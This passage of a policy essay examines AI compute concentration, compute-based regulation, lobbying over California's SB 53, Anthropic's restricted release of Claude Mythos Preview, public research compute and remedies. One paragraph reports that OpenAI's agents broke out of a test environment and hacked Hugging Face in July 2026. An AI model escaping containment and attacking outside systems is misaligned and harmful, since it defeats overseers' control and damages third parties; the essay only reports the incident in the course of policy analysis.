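The figure is less of a problem for rules that apply to whole companies. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at 40% of peak speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. No lab could put all its chips on one run, but the comparison shows how little of a lab's compute the final run takes. The rest goes to experiments, discarded models and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab needs many chips to find efficient training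 methods by running thousands of experiments, so a regulator that looked at total compute, or at the share used for research, could catch what a per-model threshold misses.

Loss would be a poor replacement. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because reinforcement learning improved the later ones. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Loss is also harder to check, because only the lab can report it, while an inspector can count chips or measure a building's electricity use without the owner's help.

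### Few owners and their inspectors

Concentration helps oversight in some ways. Five companies hold about 71% of the tracked compute, so officials who can inspect those five can reach most of it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also correct it, cut off a user or shut it down, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

But much of this advantage doesn't depend on who owns the chips. A government could register each advanced chip when the designer ships it, whoever buys it, and a large data center draws just as much power if a university owns it. The small number of chip designers and manufacturers matters more to oversight than the small number of owners. If fifty companies owned the chips, inspections would cost more, but most would still be possible.

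A few rich companies can also shape the rules that apply to them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened California's SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By October, Governor Newsom had ordered audits and a "kill switch" for the most advanced systems, according to *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (Santa Monica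 Daily Press, 2026). The companies' influence did not prevent stricter rules, but the state adopted them only after the hack.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block an AI model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in almost the same way, but uses the definition to decide what companies must plan for rather than when the government may step in.

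Governments and companies also hire from the same small group of experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports. The report discloses these jobs, and a job change is not evidence of bias. But a regulator that has to hire from the companies it supervises, or loses staff to them, may find it harder to regulate them strictly.

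The debate over open-weight models shows how hard it is to separate a company's safety argument from its interests. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering limits on such models, and Nvidia organized an open letter opposing them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that Anthropic opposes a ban in name but wants to prohibit what makes open models useful. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and competes with companies that do, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Both companies had money at stake, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

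Companies can restrict what outside inspectors publish, even when they invited the inspection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Safety is a plausible motive, since faster rivals could make a race more dangerous, but commercial advantage is equally plausible. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that they had occurred.

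In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its compute and promises to host evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Hosting them would be an improvement, but Anthropic would still choose the evaluators and could end the arrangement. A law could take both decisions away from the company.

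### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic said it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Access came through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists 12 founding organizations and roughly 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. Context Studios' *Claude Mythos* names members including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

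In early June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that it was adding about 150 organizations to the project. Ordinary customers still had no access, and neither did most universities, small software companies or independent security researchers.

Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers is strong. An attacker with the same model could have found the same security flaws, and companies need time to repair them. If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers and defenders would have received them on the same day. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the announcement, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted the argument and expected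 other models to catch up before long.

Anthropic may also have been short of chips. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed deals for more computing capacity with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and runs on Google TPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per parameter, the parameters alone would fill 53 of these chips. The guess could be far off, but a model anywhere near that size would have been hard to offer to millions of customers that spring.

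The third possibility is commercial. Partners could use a stronger model than anyone else could buy, and Anthropic could learn from them and charge a high price. The three explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | Safety | Commercial advantage | Shortage of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Anyone defending important software, competitors included | Valuable customers and allies | Those who pay most or use least |
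| What is limited | Who may use the model, and for which tasks | Who may use it | How much each partner may use |
| When access widens | After companies fix the flaws or safeguards improve | When a rival offers an equal model | When new chips arrive |

The admissions fit the safety explanation fairly well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build competing models, and a company trying to foreclose rivals would not have invited them. But all three supply Anthropic with computing and have invested in it, as has Nvidia. Context Studios does not name OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and has no such ties. A refused application from OpenAI, or from a small company with critical software, would be more informative than the list of those admitted.

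The timing doesn't show whether Anthropic had limited access for safety or because it lacked chips. Anthropic widened access in June, after partners had found thousands of flaws, but also soon after it agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data center. Its records could settle the question. If its planners had concluded before the security tests that they lacked the chips for a general release, safety would be at most half the reason. If they had set chips aside and released them after the tests, safety would be the better explanation.

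Safety was probably the main reason, because the flaws were real and the restriction matched the danger. Besanson's test for justified restrictions would have let outsiders check this without trusting Anthropic. It would also help with models that a company doesn't release at all. Anthropic described one such model only as "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up rivals. Only an inspector could tell which of these is true, because nobody outside the company can use the model.

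### What compute outsiders have

Governments have built public systems partly so that researchers don't depend on companies for compute. The largest ones announced by the end of 2025 were still much smaller than those of the leading labs.

| Program | Size | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US: National AI Research Resource pilot | Computing from federal agencies and companies for more than 400 research teams | Running since January 2024 |
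| US: Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Announced in October |
| UK: Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia chips, £225 million | Opened in July |
| UK: AI Research Resource | Twenty times larger by 2030 | Government target |
| EU: JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia chips, €500 million | Opened in September |
| EU: AI gigafactories | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each, €20 billion fund | Planned |

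Each chip in Isambard-AI and JUPITER does about as much arithmetic as an H100. Isambard-AI therefore had about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and JUPITER about 1.4%. JUPITER would need four months, with nothing else running, to train a model at California's threshold. Solstice would have perhaps a seventh of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but it serves the Energy Department's scientists and its industrial partners first. The US program for ordinary academics is much smaller. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

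Much safety work needs far less than this. A team studying how a model works inside needs its weights, and therefore an open model. Isambard-AI could hold about 340 copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro at 16 chips each, though it also serves medicine, climate science and other fields. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has priority access to the British systems.

Testing a closed model takes money and permission rather than chips. If an evaluator ran 1,000 long tasks that each produced a million tokens, the output would cost $125,000 at Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview and about $4,000 at DeepSeek's busy-hour price for V4-Pro. A small nonprofit might raise $125,000, but it would still need an invitation to use Mythos Preview. Public chips can't replace that invitation, because the developer keeps the weights.

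### Remedies that fit the cause

If companies are concentrating hardware to weaken rivals, the remedy is to stop that conduct. A competition authority could forbid contracts that reserve a site for one company's chips, challenge purchases of hardware the buyer doesn't need, or require a cloud company to serve rival developers as well as its own teams. These measures would give smaller developers, including those that publish open models, a fairer chance at existing chips. But they would help careful and reckless developers alike, and there would be more developers near the frontier to inspect. During a shortage, they would only move chips from one user to another.

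Antitrust law can also hinder safety. If competing labs agreed to limit how fast they train stronger models, the agreement could resemble the output restriction that the memory makers' customers allege. Pachocki suggested that labs adopt the limits individually, which lowers that risk. Congress could remove the risk by enacting the limits, but it would have to stop companies from using them to keep newcomers out.

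If the concentration comes from demand growing faster than supply, breaking up purchases would do little, and adding supply would work better. New memory and chip factories would lower prices for hospitals, universities and people who run models at home. They would lower prices for criminals too, and the leading labs would buy much of the output and train stronger models sooner. New factories also take years to build.

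A government that provides public compute can choose who uses it. It can give priority to security testing or medical research, check who applicants are and record what they run, which an ordinary market doesn't do. It could also use this power to favor politically convenient projects. Public purchases also add to demand while memory is scarce, though at their present size the effect would be slight.

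Reserving a share of existing hardware for researchers would give them access sooner than building new machines. The five hyperscalers held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each had to set aside 1% for accredited researchers, they would provide about 142,000, or 26 times Isambard-AI. At $2.35 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that share would rent for about $2.9 billion a year. The companies or their customers would pay, unless the government did. Accreditation would keep out most people who want to misuse the hardware, but some risk would remain, because a researcher looking for security flaws does the same work as an attacker until the researcher reports the flaw. The companies should not decide who qualifies, because some of the best projects would examine the companies' own models.

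None of these remedies would have given outsiders access to Mythos Preview. A government would need to give independent evaluators a right to test strong models before release and to see the evidence a company redacts from public reports. Each additional evaluator increases the risk that a dangerous model or a list of unfixed flaws could leak, so the right should come with strict security rules and go to a limited number of organizations that the regulator selects.
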